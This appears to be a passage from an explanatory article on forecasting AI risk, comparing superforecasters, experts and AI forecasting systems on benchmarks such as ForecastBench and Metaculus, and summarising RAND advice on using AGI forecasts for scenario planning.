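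Superforecasters have changed their views more than experts have. Both groups rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups.

The same survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, with a median date of 2047 if that happens. This implies about a 40% chance by 2047. In 2022 the XPT's superforecasters had put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI came by 2070. Multiplying the two gives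 0.4%, and the chance that AGI arrives between 2047 and 2070 would add to this. The result is roughly two to three times their earlier 0.225%, though the definitions differ and the two groups are not the same people. Correcting for faster progress therefore raises the superforecasters' estimate but leaves it well below the experts' 2% to 6% and Samotsvety's 25%.

Even a careful survey can leave readers confused about what respondents were asked. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers to one of its LEAP panel's questions, about future scenarios, as the respondents' own probabilities for each scenario. The question had asked them to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, and the institute had to revise its description after the panel launched, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. Predicting that 70% of experts will call progress "moderate"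 is different from giving moderate progress a 70% chance.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now compete with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In October 2025, superforecasters were still modestly ahead on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, the institute could no longer detect a difference between superforecasters and several systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* adds that Cassi's system scored better than the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets.

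The company Good Judgment disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters' answers date from July 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with later systems. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, without the teamwork that usually improves their forecasts. And the systems may be copying market prices, since one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus (2026) tested the copying claim in *The copier line* and found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had reliably beaten the prices. Because that includes the superforecasters, the finding counts against the benchmark's market questions more than against AI.

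Metaculus runs a more current comparison, in which people and AI systems forecast the same new questions. A team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in the spring of 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, though *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the professionals still beat every individual system. These results support the institute's conclusion that people and AI systems are now close, even though Good Judgment is right that the 2024 answers are a poor baseline.

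AI forecasters could make it easier to study whether forecasting skill transfers. They can answer the thousands of questions about unlikely events needed to show that a forecaster overestimates small risks. Researchers can also give the same system questions that differ only in subject, time horizon or rarity and measure how its accuracy changes.

Early results suggest that skill does not carry over automatically. About a year ago, the institute found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as whether one party winning an election would make a stock market crash more or less likely. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement, but think AI is still behind superforecasters on such questions. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but fell slightly short of market prices on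 a harder set of questions. They also warn that superforecasters' skill in one field does not necessarily transfer to another.

However, AI forecasts of catastrophe cannot be checked against an outcome either. If a system with an excellent record estimated a 2% chance of extinction, people would have the same reasons to doubt it as they have with a superforecaster. Its estimate wouldn't be independent of human estimates, because it learns from what people have written, including the XPT's published medians. AI systems have also tended to underestimate AI progress, as people have. It is one of the subjects they have forecast worst, and the one on which people most want their help.

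### Using forecasts to plan

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report from the American policy research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues consider when AGI will arrive. The difficulty is similar to that of forecasting whether AGI will kill everyone, because AGI has not arrived and so nobody has a record of predicting it. A forecaster who is well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores may be badly calibrated on a vaguer question about the distant future. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding whether superforecasters' knowledge of forecasting matters more than AI researchers' knowledge of AI.

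That last judgment is a little too strong, since experts had an advantage on questions about AI benchmarks in the XPT. But those questions closed within three years, and nobody knows whether the advantage would hold over decades.

Sarma and colleagues put trends in computing power and investment in their most robust category of signals, along with the general shift toward earlier AGI dates across several forecasting methods. They put specific dates in the least robust category, because those have no track record and depend heavily on the forecaster's assumptions. An AI extinction probability would presumably belong there too, since it depends on a date and on much else.

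Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to build scenarios, not as exact numbers to optimize around. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible and would have grave consequences. For AI, officials could plan responses to several possible futures and decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such triggers: AI completing several-week software projects without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. They also want forecasters to say how the odds would change under different policies, since officials can't decide what to do from a 20% estimate alone.

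Officials can use scenario planning without believing that skill at forecasting elections carries over to forecasting human extinction. They can plan for a loss of control over AI whether its probability is 0.38% or 3%. But planners can't prepare equally for everything they can imagine, and calling a scenario "plausible" is already a rough judgment of its probability. Scenario planning works best for preparations that take little money or effort, because writing a scenario doesn't show whether the risk is high enough to justify a much larger sacrifice, such as a long pause.
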